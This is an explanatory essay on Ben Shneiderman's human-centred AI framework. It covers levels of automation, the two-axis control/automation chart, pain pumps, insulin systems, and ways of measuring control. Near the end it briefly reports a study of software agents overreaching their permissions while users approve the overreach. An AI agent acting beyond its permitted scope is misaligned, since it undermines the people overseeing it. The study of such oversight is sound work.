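# Human-centred design of AI systems: Shneiderman's "second Copernican revolution" and its use in industrial interaction design

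## What Shneiderman argues, and what he argues against

Human-centred AI (HCAI) is an approach to designing artificial intelligence systems that aims to extend people's abilities while leaving them in control. One of its best-known advocates is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and founding director of its Human-Computer Interaction Lab. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that people can use well. Shneiderman applied that field's concerns to AI in several papers in 2020 and a book in 2022.

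In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas* (2020), Shneiderman objects that designers of AI systems put algorithms and AI methods at the centre of their thinking. He wants them to put people there instead, a change he calls "in effect, a second Copernican Revolution". Engineers often speak of keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that an algorithm runs and a person approves, corrects or halts its output. But in Shneiderman's view, as San Martín (2025) summarises it in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, people direct and AI is a supporting component in *their* loop. Shneiderman's slogan, from *Human-Centered AI* (2021), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop." He suspects that many people who ask for a human in the loop grant human control grudgingly and would prefer a system complete enough to do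 without it.

The first of the title's three ideas is that designers should treat human control and automation as two separate quantities, so that a system can have a great deal of both. The second is that they should describe machines as tools, appliances and remotely operated devices rather than as intelligent teammates. The third is that engineering teams, the managers above them, and industry-wide bodies that certify the result should share the work of making AI dependable.

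Shneiderman objects to autonomy-centred design, which takes a machine acting without human direction as its goal, not to AI itself. When a *New York Times* profile in May 2020 portrayed him as a critic of AI, he told Maryland's Institute for Systems Research that he was really an advocate of human-computer interaction. In the 2021 essay he calls the autonomy-centred starting point dangerous, and he cites stock-market flash crashes, autonomous missile failures in the second Iraq War, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These examples show how serious the failures can be, but they are weak evidence for his claim because the list includes no count of the accidents that people cause when they are in control.

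### The ten levels

The view he wants to replace has a standard reference. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance, and the ten levels of automation that engineers still cite go back to their work. From least automated to most, they run as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
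2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
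10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020), Shneiderman objects that a single line of this kind forces a trade-off in which each step towards automation reduces human control. He finds the same assumption in the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars and in his own textbook. In slides for a 2021 lecture, *Human-Centered AI: A New Synthesis*, he contrasts the 1986 edition's phrase about "balancing" automation and human control with the 2016 edition's phrase about ensuring human control *while* increasing automation.

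The list itself gives him some support. Between levels 7 and 10, the computer's share of the task barely changes, because it already decides and acts alone, but the person is told less. The scale therefore measures at least two things, and a designer could in principle change one without changing the other.

Shneiderman's criticism may be unfair to Sheridan and Verplank, who emphasised the human operator. In 1978 they advised adding modest computer aids to remotely operated vehicles and leaving the higher-level planning to people. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. The same year he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), so that a designer could automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. Shneiderman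 thinks this refinement still implies that full automation is the goal. That reading seems too harsh, because ranking the levels doesn't make the top one best, and other researchers in the 1990s explored the middle levels precisely as a way to keep operators involved. His criticism of how others used the scale is better supported. He quotes a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, judged the levels "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

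### Why researchers want autonomy

Shneiderman traces the appeal of autonomy to a confusion between two goals of AI research: the emulation goal of building machines that match human abilities, and the application goal of building useful products with AI methods. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a web summary of his papers and book, he calls both goals valuable but considers it an error to apply the first to product design. A researcher who wants to reproduce human conversation has good reason to make a machine talk like a person, but the designer of a ticket machine does not, and will probably serve travellers better with something they can understand, predict and control.

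This is a plausible account of bad product design, but it leaves out much of why people want autonomous machines, some of which Shneiderman himself discusses. The clearest reason is speed. An airbag must deploy before a person could react, and he accepts full computer control there, as he does for anti-lock brakes and pacemakers. Another reason is human error. Supporters of self-driving cars point to the accidents that drivers cause, and Shneiderman too wants machines to overrule people in some situations. He approves of an ignition lock that tests a driver's breath for alcohol, train controls that prevent excessive speed on curves, and the aircraft interlock that blocks reverse thrust until the landing gear registers contact with the ground.

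Critics of automation since Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of automation" (1983) have pointed out that supervising an automated system is hard work, because people cannot be sure what it will do next, and that they often perform worse as a result. Shneiderman takes this as a reason to want less machine autonomy, but a supporter of autonomy can take it as a reason to automate fully and remove the supervisor. Which of them is right depends on whether the machine can handle the situations in which the supervisor would have stepped in.

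Much of the dispute depends on that question, and Shneiderman gives two separate answers. The first is about capability. In the 2021 essay he writes that machine-learning systems fail in novel situations and repeat the past. His example is Google Flu Trends, a project begun in 2008 that predicted flu outbreaks from internet searches. It worked until people's search habits and Google's search algorithms changed, and Google shut it down. This argument becomes weaker as machines improve, and they have improved a great deal since 2021. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026), who shares Shneiderman's commitment to human authority, already describes AI systems that adapt, start actions on their own and may serve as collaborators as well as tools.

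His other answer is that people are responsible for what happens when they use a machine, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do. This argument holds even if the machine is better at the task than they are. But it supports control by whoever is responsible, which may be a company or a hospital rather than the person using the device.

### Rationalists and empiricists

Shneiderman traces the two approaches to an old division in philosophy, which he describes in the 2021 essay as Aristotle's rationalism against Leonardo da Vinci's empiricism. Rationalists, on his account, trust logic, fixed categories and formal methods, and can work without leaving the laboratory or the living room. Empiricists go out to observe the world and revise their beliefs when it surprises them. He puts Descartes and the statistician Ronald Fisher with Aristotle, and Galileo, David Hume and the statistician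 John Tukey with Leonardo. Most AI research is rationalist, he says, because researchers value algorithms for their elegance and efficiency, whereas human-centred designers watch people at work.

This does not hold up well as history. Aristotle was one of the great observers of antiquity. He opened eggs at successive stages to describe how chick embryos grow, and his division of animals, which Shneiderman cites as an example of rationalist category-making, came from that kind of observation. Fisher made his name designing field experiments at an agricultural station. Galileo thought that the book of nature was written in mathematics. Placing modern AI among the rationalists is odder still, because a system that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of data, with no theory of causes supplied in advance, is closer to Hume's account of the mind than to Descartes's. Shneiderman himself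 mentions AI advocates who say that enough data makes causal theories unnecessary, a view far from rationalism.

Even without the appeal to Aristotle, Shneiderman's contrast between two ways people judge their own work still holds. One group looks at how well an algorithm scores on a defined task, while the other looks at what happens when a nurse or a driver uses the system on an ordinary day. Shneiderman's career gave him reason to care about the difference. He wrote his doctorate on data structures, but his views began to shift when he taught programming at a community college and saw students struggle with things he had thought obvious. He then learned experimental methods from the psychologist Richard Mayer. The contrast also gives a way to judge any project that claims to be human-centred, by checking whether anyone observed the people concerned and measured how they did.

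### Six rules and a lift

For the design of the interface itself Shneiderman offers six rules. He names them the Prometheus Principles, after the figure in Greek myth who gave people fire:

- consistent interfaces, so that people can form, express and revise what they intend;
- a continuous visual display of the objects and actions that matter to them;
- actions that are rapid, incremental and reversible;
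- feedback that acknowledges each action;
- indicators that show progress;
- reports that confirm completion.

The rules continue his earlier work on "direct manipulation", the style of interface in which a person, for example, drags a file icon onto a bin icon and hears a sound when it lands there. He claims that the same rules can keep people in charge of much more automated machines, and his everyday example is the lift.

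| Stage | What the passenger does | What the lift does | What the passenger learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling | Presses up or down on a two-button panel | Lights the button | The request has registered |
| Waiting | Watches the floor display | Shows which floor the lift is on | Roughly how long the wait will be |
| Boarding | Steps in | Opens its doors and sounds a tone | The lift is here |
| Choosing | Presses the button for a floor | Lights the button and closes the doors | The destination has registered |
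| Riding | Watches the floor display | Shows each floor in turn | How far there is to go |
| Arriving | Steps out | Sounds a tone and opens its doors | The trip is over |

The lift also relies on a great deal of automation that the passenger never touches. Algorithms position several lifts according to the time of day and the number of people waiting. The doors open only at a floor, detectors stop them closing on anyone, and triply redundant safety systems prevent a fall even if the power fails or a cable breaks. Firefighters and removal crews have override controls. Nearly everything except the choice of destination is automated, yet few passengers feel that the lift has taken charge of them.

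The lift is a good example, though an easy one. A panel of buttons covers everything a passenger could want, and the shaft is a predictable environment. Shneiderman himself notes that standard settings such as lift shafts can come under greater computer control. Even here one of the rules fits badly, since many lifts give passengers no way to cancel a wrong floor. The rules face a larger problem with systems whose results the user could not have listed beforehand. A lift passenger needs little feedback beyond a light confirming the request, but a doctor who asks a program for a diagnosis needs to know whether the answer is right, which acknowledgements, progress bars and completion reports do not show.

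Shneiderman mentions in passing that the automatic lift in his example replaced a human operator. Passengers gained direct control, but lift attendants lost their work. Whether that counts as human-centred depends on which of these groups one considers, and his six rules do not cover this question.

### Copernicus, Kant and Cooley

An obvious objection to the name "second Copernican revolution" is that Shneiderman puts people at the centre, while Copernicus's name has come to stand for discoveries that make humanity less central. Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth moves round the Sun with the other planets and is not the centre of the universe. San Martín writes that Shneiderman "restores" people to the centre, which would make his position closer to that of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer whose Earth-centred system Copernicus overturned.

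Immanuel Kant's use of the image fits better. In the preface to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Kant observed that philosophers had always assumed that knowledge must conform to its objects, and proposed assuming instead that objects must conform to our way of knowing them. He compared this to Copernicus, who had made no headway by supposing that the stars turned round the observer and so tried letting the observer turn. Kant borrowed the tactic of swapping which thing adjusts to which, and Shneiderman does the same when he asks machines to conform to people. Bertrand Russell raised the same objection to Kant, saying that he had carried out a "Ptolemaic counter-revolution" because he put man back at the centre.

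The parallel with Kant is limited, because Kant was describing what he took to be an inescapable condition of all knowledge, while Shneiderman is recommending something that designers can ignore and often do. If the revolution means making machines adapt to people, it is also not new. Xu dates that change to the years after the Second World War, when engineers began to design equipment to suit operators rather than rely on selecting and training operators to suit the equipment. Xu adds that Donald Norman and others argued for human-centred design in the 1980s, when personal computers were reaching non-experts.

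*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, calls Shneiderman's work the most comprehensive and forceful modern version of the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1960s idea of using computers to augment human intellect. Shneiderman himself describes a fifty-year debate between artificial intelligence and "intelligence augmentation", and thinks designers can now drop the debate and combine the two.

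The more awkward predecessor is Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist at the British company Lucas Aerospace, who called for "human-centred" systems some forty years before Shneiderman. In *Architect or Bee?* (1980), Cooley argued that computer-aided design and automatic machine tools were taking the judgement out of skilled work, and that engineers could instead build systems that drew on workers' skill. Shneiderman agrees with him on this, but usually writes about people using a device that somebody else has already chosen. Cooley also wanted workers to have a say in which machines a company built and bought. He had helped to draw up the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which the company's employees proposed socially useful products for it to make.

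That difference still matters in practice. San Martín reports a survey by Miguel Jiménez-Crespo of 50 translators working in the United States, who expected to lose control over how AI entered their work. They blamed the agencies and clients who imposed it on them, not the technology itself. An interface that followed all six rules would not address that complaint. Shneiderman's reversal is therefore a revival of Cooley's ideas, and a narrower one in one respect. Shneiderman's own contribution is to separate control from automation and to provide a set of practices that a machine learning engineering team could adopt.

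### Is "human-centred" an empty phrase?

The term "human-centred AI" has many meanings. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) lists several definitions that have little in common. It also reports that Tara Capel and Margot Brereton's 2023 review of the research found four clusters of work: explainable AI, methods for designing and evaluating AI, teaming people with AI, and AI ethics. Shneiderman, the field's best-known advocate, rejects the language of teaming and denies that computers are teammates at all, so a paper can count as human-centred AI while recommending what he warns against.

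The phrase is also broad enough to suit politicians. According to one reply to Shneiderman in *Maintaining Control Over AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), "human-centric" is a core goal of the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and of the G20's guidelines, and more than 50 countries had endorsed them. Another reply calls for "human values first", which widens the term further. Governments that agree on little else can all endorse the term, partly because it commits them to few specific actions.

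In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026), a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, makes the more radical complaint that AI cannot be anything but human-centred. In Guest's view, proposals to put humans at the centre overlook that they are already there. Guest defines AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to perform some part of human mental labour. This definition includes an abacus and even an alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper" who woke people for work. Human thought is always part of this relationship but is often hidden, as with the low-paid workers who correct a chatbot's output.

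Guest then sorts these relationships by their effect on people. Replacement leaves human thinking unaffected, enhancement improves it, and displacement harms it by eroding skill. Guest classifies uses rather than devices. The article's 2025 preprint gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is likely to enhance the arithmetic of an adult who can already add but displaces that of a child who has yet to learn.

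Some researchers have responded to the charge of vagueness with sharper definitions. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) tries to define a human-centred AI agent in technical terms, and *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) offers a framework for the concept and studies how AI practitioners understand it. But each new definition also adds to the list of existing definitions.

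A better reply is that Shneiderman's own version excludes many systems, because it requires that people can set a system's goals, foresee what it will do, and change or stop it. This also meets part of Guest's objection, because people can be present in an AI system without having any control over it, and Guest, in distinguishing three types, assumes that some arrangements treat people better than others. Guest's objection is stronger on the question of skill. The child with the calculator sets the goal, can predict what the machine will do and can switch it off, so the child is in control by Shneiderman's test but is not learning to add. Shneiderman lists the loss of skill among the difficult questions that remain, along with the problem of staying alert when there is little to do.

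Shneiderman also concedes that control and autonomy lack objective measures, and in 2020 he named developing them as an important task for future research. Until these exist, two designers can disagree about how much control a product gives its users and have no agreed way to settle it.

### Three industrial projects

Without a general measure, one can look at particular systems instead. Wallach, Flohr and colleagues (2021) did so soon after Shneiderman's papers appeared, in *Exercises in Human-Centered AI: On Shneiderman's Second Copernican Revolution*. It is a two-page abstract of a talk, printed in the proceedings of the 2021 Upper Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium. Dieter Wallach and Sven Fackert worked at the Hochschule Kaiserslautern, a German university of applied sciences, and Lukas Flohr and Annika Kaltenhauser at Ergosign, a German design company. German federal ministries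 funded the work.

Wallach and colleagues take a milder position than the subtitle implies. They read Shneiderman as asking for a "reunification" of two views, people in the loop around algorithms and AI in the loop around people, though he calls for a reversal. They then describe three projects. The first, IMEDALytics, is a decision support system that gives intensive-care doctors assessments and suggestions but leaves the decision to them. The designers began by observing and interviewing staff, and asked how the software could make suggestions without undermining the doctors' sense of their own competence. The second project involves driverless buses that passengers summon on demand, with no timetable, no fixed stops and no driver to answer questions. The team designed phone and on-board displays for these buses and tested them first in video-based laboratory set-ups, then on real roads.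 The third is a tool for testing interface prototypes. It generates simulated users from a psychological theory of memory, attention and movement, and predicts how efficiently real people would work with designs ranging from phone apps to riveting machines for building aircraft.

The abstract states that the simulated users successfully predict human performance, but it contains no measurements. It concludes generally that user research and collaborative design lead to better experiences and so make people more likely to adopt AI systems. A design company can reasonably care about adoption, but adoption differs from control, since people adopt plenty of products that give them very little control.

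The projects are more useful as tests of Shneiderman's argument than as illustrations of it, because two of them fit it poorly. A passenger in a driverless bus has no control over the driving, however good the display. The prototyping tool imitates human behaviour to make a useful product, so it combines two goals that Shneiderman wants designers to keep distinct. The intensive-care system is the closest to what he had in mind, because an expert makes the decision with information from the software.

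## Patient-controlled pain pumps: human control and automation as two separate scales

Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework plots automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical one. Unlike the ten-level scale, it can show a device that is high on both, and Shneiderman usually wants designers to aim for that upper right corner. His worked example is a machine that gives morphine to people in severe pain after surgery, with advanced cancer or in a hospice.

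### Four ways to give morphine

The simplest design is a bag that drips morphine at a fixed rate. A doctor or nurse chooses the rate, and nobody adjusts it until a member of staff returns. Shneiderman places this design in the lower left of his graph, with low human control and low automation. It fails because the drip doesn't adjust as the patient's pain varies. A rate that suits a patient lying still may be too low when they get up to walk and too high when they are asleep.

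The "automatic dispenser", as Shneiderman's slides for a June 2021 talk label it, goes in the lower right. It sets each dose based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, and the patient has no control over it. Shneiderman points out that the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. The machine could therefore give too little medication to someone who is lying still because moving hurts.

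The "patient-guided dispenser", in the upper left, gives a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger. Hospitals already use such pumps and call the method patient-controlled analgesia. To prevent overdoses, the pump has an interlock, a built-in block on dangerous actions. After each dose the trigger does not work for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and the pump caps the total dose over a period of 1 to 4 hours. Drowsiness also gives some protection, because a patient who has had too much morphine tends to fall asleep and stop squeezing, but this fails if a well-meaning relative squeezes for them. Motamed (2022), in *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain*, still lists respiratory depression, or dangerously weak breathing, among the common complications. Some patients cannot use a trigger. According to *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*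 (2026), the best candidates in intensive care are awake, cooperative and stable, but many patients there are not.

Shneiderman's preferred design, in the upper right, keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning, which set the dose to suit the patient and the disease. The device explains to patients how it works and why it limits their medication. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power cuts and other failures, and review the records to improve the next pump model.

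This last design also takes some control away from the patient. With an ordinary pump, every squeeze delivers the same amount, so the patient can learn what a squeeze does. When an algorithm sets the dose, a squeeze can deliver different amounts at different times. The patient is then less able to predict what the pump will do, which is part of having control, and an on-screen explanation may restore only some of that predictability.

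It is also unclear whose control the vertical axis measures. Shneiderman rates the drip low because the patient cannot control it, but the nurse who sets the flow has complete control. If staff in the control centre cut off a patient's doses, the staff gain control and the patient loses it, and a single axis cannot show both changes.

### A lockout and a dose limit in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that each squeeze delivers 1 mg of morphine, the lockout is 8 minutes, and the pump gives no more than 20 mg in any 4 hours. A patient who squeezes at every opportunity gets doses at 0, 8 and 16 minutes and so on. The lockout alone would allow 240 ÷ 8 = 30 doses in 4 hours, or 30 mg. But the patient reaches the 20 mg limit with the 20th dose, after 19 × 8 = 152 minutes. Further squeezes then deliver nothing until the first dose is 4 hours old, 88 minutes later.

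| Lockout | Most in 4 hours from the lockout alone | Time at which the patient reaches 20 mg | Wait for the next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 40 mg | 1 h 54 min | 2 h 6 min |
| 8 minutes | 30 mg | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 28 min |
| 10 minutes | 24 mg | 3 h 10 min | 50 min |

The lockout gives each dose time to work before the patient can ask for another, while the total limit stops doses from building up. The two settings interact, because a shorter lockout brings faster relief at first but a longer gap without doses later. With a lockout of 12 minutes or more, the 20 mg limit would never block a dose, since the lockout alone would allow at most 20 doses.

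The patient decides when to take a dose, but only within limits that a clinician has set. A patient who reaches the limit may squeeze the trigger for an hour or two without effect, which is a good reason for Shneiderman's demand that the device provide an explanation.

### The regions of the chart

Shneiderman thinks some devices belong outside the upper right. He reserves part of the lower right for devices that must act rapidly, such as airbags, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Nobody can correct their mistakes in time, so he asks for extensive testing beforehand and monitoring in use. Part of the upper left is for human mastery, such as playing the piano, riding a bicycle or baking. People do these things partly for the satisfaction of doing them well, so automating them would defeat the purpose. The lower left holds simple devices such as clocks, mousetraps, music boxes and landmines.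 The chart shows how people operate a device, not how much harm it can do, so music boxes and landmines fall in the same corner.

Two grey strips mark danger. The strip along the right-hand edge represents excessive automation, where Shneiderman puts the Boeing 737 MAX. He also cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which, in its report on a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, warned against adding automation "because we can". The strip along the top edge represents excessive human control, where a device lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman regards such mistakes as design failures. One of his remedies is an interlock, such as the one that keeps a self-cleaning oven's door locked above 600°F (about 315°C).

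Interlocks can be overdone, and Shneiderman complains about cars that lock their doors too often. They are also hard to place on either axis. An interlock removes one of the user's options but can make it safe to leave the others, and it can restrict the machine too. Shneiderman extends the idea to software that checks whether an algorithm's inputs and outputs fall within an allowed range, so the example's 20 mg limit could apply equally to an impatient user and a faulty dosing model.

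The chart does not show where "high" ends and "excessive" begins. Engineers can easily place the 737 MAX in the grey strip now, but they needed to do so before the crashes, which would have required a way to measure both axes.

### What trials of pain pumps found

*Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia*, a 2015 review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled 49 randomised trials of pain relief after surgery. In these trials, 1,725 patients used a pump and 1,687 received opioids in some other way, such as from a nurse when they asked. On a scale from 0 to 100, pain over the first day was 9 points lower with the pump (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). Satisfaction differed more, with 81% of pump users satisfied against 61% of the others. Pump users took about 7 mg more morphine, or its equivalent, on the first day, and 15% of them had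 itching, against 8% of the others. Other side effects were about equally common in the two groups, and hospital stays were equally long.

This comparison supports Shneiderman better than his own four designs do. A pump measures out the drug, delivers it and keeps count, which a nurse would otherwise do. It also lets the patient decide when to have a dose without waiting for anyone. The pump increased both automation and the patient's control, and patients had less pain.

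The benefit is modest, though, and Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate to low in quality. Some of the relief may come from the extra morphine rather than better timing. Patients also knew whether they were holding a trigger, which could affect how they rated pain and satisfaction. The trials provide little evidence about rare harms. If a pump caused one death in every thousand patients, a group of 1,725 would have about two such deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

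The trigger also does not seem to help after every operation. In *Oral Versus Patient-Controlled Opioids Analgesia for Total Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, Kahlon, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) pooled nine trials with 726 patients who had a knee or hip replaced, and found little or no difference in pain at rest between patients with pumps and patients who took opioids by mouth.

All of these trials concern the ordinary pump or its alternatives, not the design Shneiderman prefers, which has learned doses and a control centre.

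### Insulin with and without announced meals

Automated insulin delivery is a harder test because engineers have automated decisions that the user used to make. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it for life. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the body over years, while too much can make glucose dangerously low within hours. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it.

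Most commercial systems are "hybrid", meaning the algorithm adjusts the background insulin supply while the user announces meals, usually by entering the amount of carbohydrate. One example is CamAPS FX, a phone app made by the British company CamDiab. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* reports that its algorithm changes the insulin supply every 8 to 12 minutes to reach a glucose target of 105 mg/dL, which the user can set between 80 and 198 and vary by time of day. According to *Participants’ experiences of living with cystic fibrosis related diabetes*, the user can also enter mealtime doses and press "Boost" or "Ease-off" to make the algorithm give more or less insulin.

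Researchers judge these systems mainly by time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL). *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (2025) pooled 37 trials of hybrid systems and found an average of 70.8% in studies of adults and 64.1% in studies of younger people.

Announcing meals is a chore, and people forget to do it or misjudge the carbohydrate. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) recounts how people with diabetes and their families wrote their own open-source software before any company sold an automated system. Some of them later adjusted it so they could stop announcing meals. The software detects an unexpected rise in glucose and responds with a series of very small insulin doses. As of January 2026, no regulator had cleared a commercial system for use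 without meal announcements.

CLOSE-IT is the longest trial of the idea. Adults with type 1 diabetes used the open-source system for 12 weeks while announcing meals, and then half of them stopped announcing meals for another 12 weeks. In the preliminary results, time in range was 66% for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2. The smaller Pancreas4ALL study tested 16 adolescents over three-day periods with exact carbohydrate entries, rough meal announcements and no announcements. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three conditions, but the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

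Results for a single meal look worse. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (2025), adults using CamAPS FX ate a standard meal without a mealtime dose. Over 8 hours, their glucose was in range 49.3% of the time with a faster insulin and 39.9% with a standard one, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are not comparable with those from CLOSE-IT, which used different software and counted nights and quiet hours as well as meals. They do show why users have had to announce meals, since injected insulin acts slowly and an algorithm that responds only after glucose rises starts late.

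Full automation has a clearer advantage when the alternative is poor. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes a trial in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who also needed dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with a fully automatic system and 37.7% with conventional insulin treatment, and they had slightly less low glucose with the automatic system. One patient had severely low glucose during the automatic period, while the algorithm was not running.

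Someone who stops announcing meals in the open-source system gives up a decision that comes up several times a day. They still report exercise, deal with changes in how their body responds to insulin and repair faults, and they can go back to announcing at the next meal. The change increases automation a good deal but reduces their control over their own treatment only a little, or not at all, depending on what counts as control.

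### Are the two scales independent?

Shneiderman makes the fairly weak claim that good design *can* achieve high levels of both human control and automation, so examples are enough to establish it. The pain pump is one example, and the phone camera is another. The camera sets focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer tap the screen to focus somewhere else. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* goes further and calls the axes independent. If that were true, a designer could add automation and expect control to stay the same.

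Xu labels the horizontal axis "degree of AI autonomy", and Shneiderman often writes "automation/autonomy" as if the two were the same. If automation means the machine's share of the work, a person can keep control while the machine does nearly all of it. But autonomy can mean acting without human direction, and high autonomy in that sense nearly contradicts high human control.

The four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens help to explain when the axes come apart, and they fit Shneiderman's examples well.

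| Stage | Ordinary pain pump | Shneiderman's preferred pump | Hybrid insulin system | Insulin without announced meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Patient feels pain | Patient feels pain, sensors add readings | Sensor measures glucose, user reports meals | Sensor measures glucose |
| Analysing it | Patient judges whether the pain needs a dose | Patient judges the pain, algorithm estimates a suitable dose | Algorithm predicts glucose, user estimates carbohydrate | Algorithm infers a meal from rising glucose |
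| Choosing an action | Patient chooses when, clinician has fixed how much | Patient chooses when, algorithm chooses how much | Algorithm sets the background supply, user sets or triggers mealtime doses | Algorithm |
| Carrying it out | Pump | Pump | Pump | Pump |

Automating the last stage takes almost no control away from the user, because the pump only does what somebody has already chosen. Automating the first two can increase the user's control by giving them better information. The conflict arises at the third stage, because if the machine chooses the dose, a person cannot also choose it, however the interface is designed. For any single decision, the old trade-off between control and automation still holds.

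The person can keep control at a higher level by choosing the target, setting limits and stopping the machine. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes the same change in aviation, where autopilots and computerised flight controls turned pilots from direct operators into people who adjust parameters and set boundaries. In Shneiderman's upper right corner, people therefore often give up control over single actions and gain or keep control over goals.

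The value of that swap depends on whether the machine can measure what the person wants. A person with diabetes can set a glucose target and leave the rest to the algorithm, because the sensor measures glucose directly enough to guide the dosing. A patient in pain needs a different kind of control, although the two cases look alike on the chart. The patient could ask for "pain no worse than 3 out of 10", but no sensor could measure whether the machine had succeeded, so the patient needs to keep the trigger.

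People are also not always good at setting limits in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with software agents, programs that take a goal and choose the steps themselves. In the first sample, participants who wrote rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one at a time, though the rule-writing group had only 16 people. When the program asked for permission to overreach, rule-writers in the full study agreed 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. Writing the rules may have made them less watchful. Experience may help, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often.

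### Attempts to measure control

Since Shneiderman called for objective measures in 2020, most attempts to measure control have recorded how much control people *feel* they have, which psychologists call the sense of agency. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023) treats control and the sense of agency as closely related when it applies his chart to teaching software. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, uses a six-item questionnaire. It notes that results from less direct methods, such as asking people how much time passed between an action and its effect, may not predict how users fare.

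Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested whether automation lowers people's feeling of control. They had 43 students inflate a balloon on a screen, earning money with each pump and losing it if the balloon burst. The computer always did the pumping and the student could always stop it, but pumping began in one of four ways. The student chose both the key and the moment, chose only the moment, pressed a given key on cue, or watched the computer start by itself. Felt control fell at each step, from 5.12 to 4.58, 4.10 and 3.77 on a 7-point scale.

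The decision that mattered for the students' earnings was when to stop, and they had the same power to stop at every level. Their sense of control fell by more than a point while their control over the result stayed the same, so the fall is weaker evidence against independent axes than it first appears. In another experiment, Chen and Zhang added a warning that the balloon might burst. Felt control rose from 3.46 to 3.91 as the warning became more reliable, so the feeling also depends on how well a machine works. Maximising felt control is not obviously good, because students took more risks on the rounds in which they felt more in control.

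Drivers' impressions of an automated car can also differ from what the car is doing. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with automated steering that sometimes headed for a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode the driver and the machine steered together, and in the other the machine gave way when the driver pushed hard enough. The researchers predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings of the experience, and confirmed one: drivers felt that the car understood them better when they had to fight the steering wheel less. The car was following a recorded path and could not understand them.

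None of the five predictions about "sufficient control" was confirmed. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported *more* control, the reverse of what the researchers expected. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger movement, which may feel more like being in charge. With 24 people from one university, the study is weak evidence about drivers in general, and they present it as a trial of their method. Still, a designer who relied on such ratings could come to prefer a car in which people react too late.

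It may be easier to measure just one part of control, the ability to foresee what a machine will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found no validated questionnaire on how predictable people find a system, so it develops one. This again measures only what users perceive.

Other researchers have tried to score the system instead of the user. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives an AI system three scores from 0 to 1. They rise as the system gains authority to decide, as people become less able to override it, and as failures take longer to detect. The overall level of automation is the largest of the three:

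A = max(A_decision, A_override, A_detection)

A pump whose algorithm chooses every dose, but which the patient can stop at once and whose failures show immediately, scores max(1, 0, 0) = 1. If nobody can stop the pump and its failures stay hidden, it scores max(1, 1, 1) = 1. The formula treats the two pumps as equally automated, although Shneiderman wants designers to see the difference between them. An average would give 0.33 and 1. The paper uses the maximum because one weakness can be enough to let harm go unchecked. That is a sensible precaution in a risk assessment, but using the maximum to measure control puts human control and automation back on a single scale.

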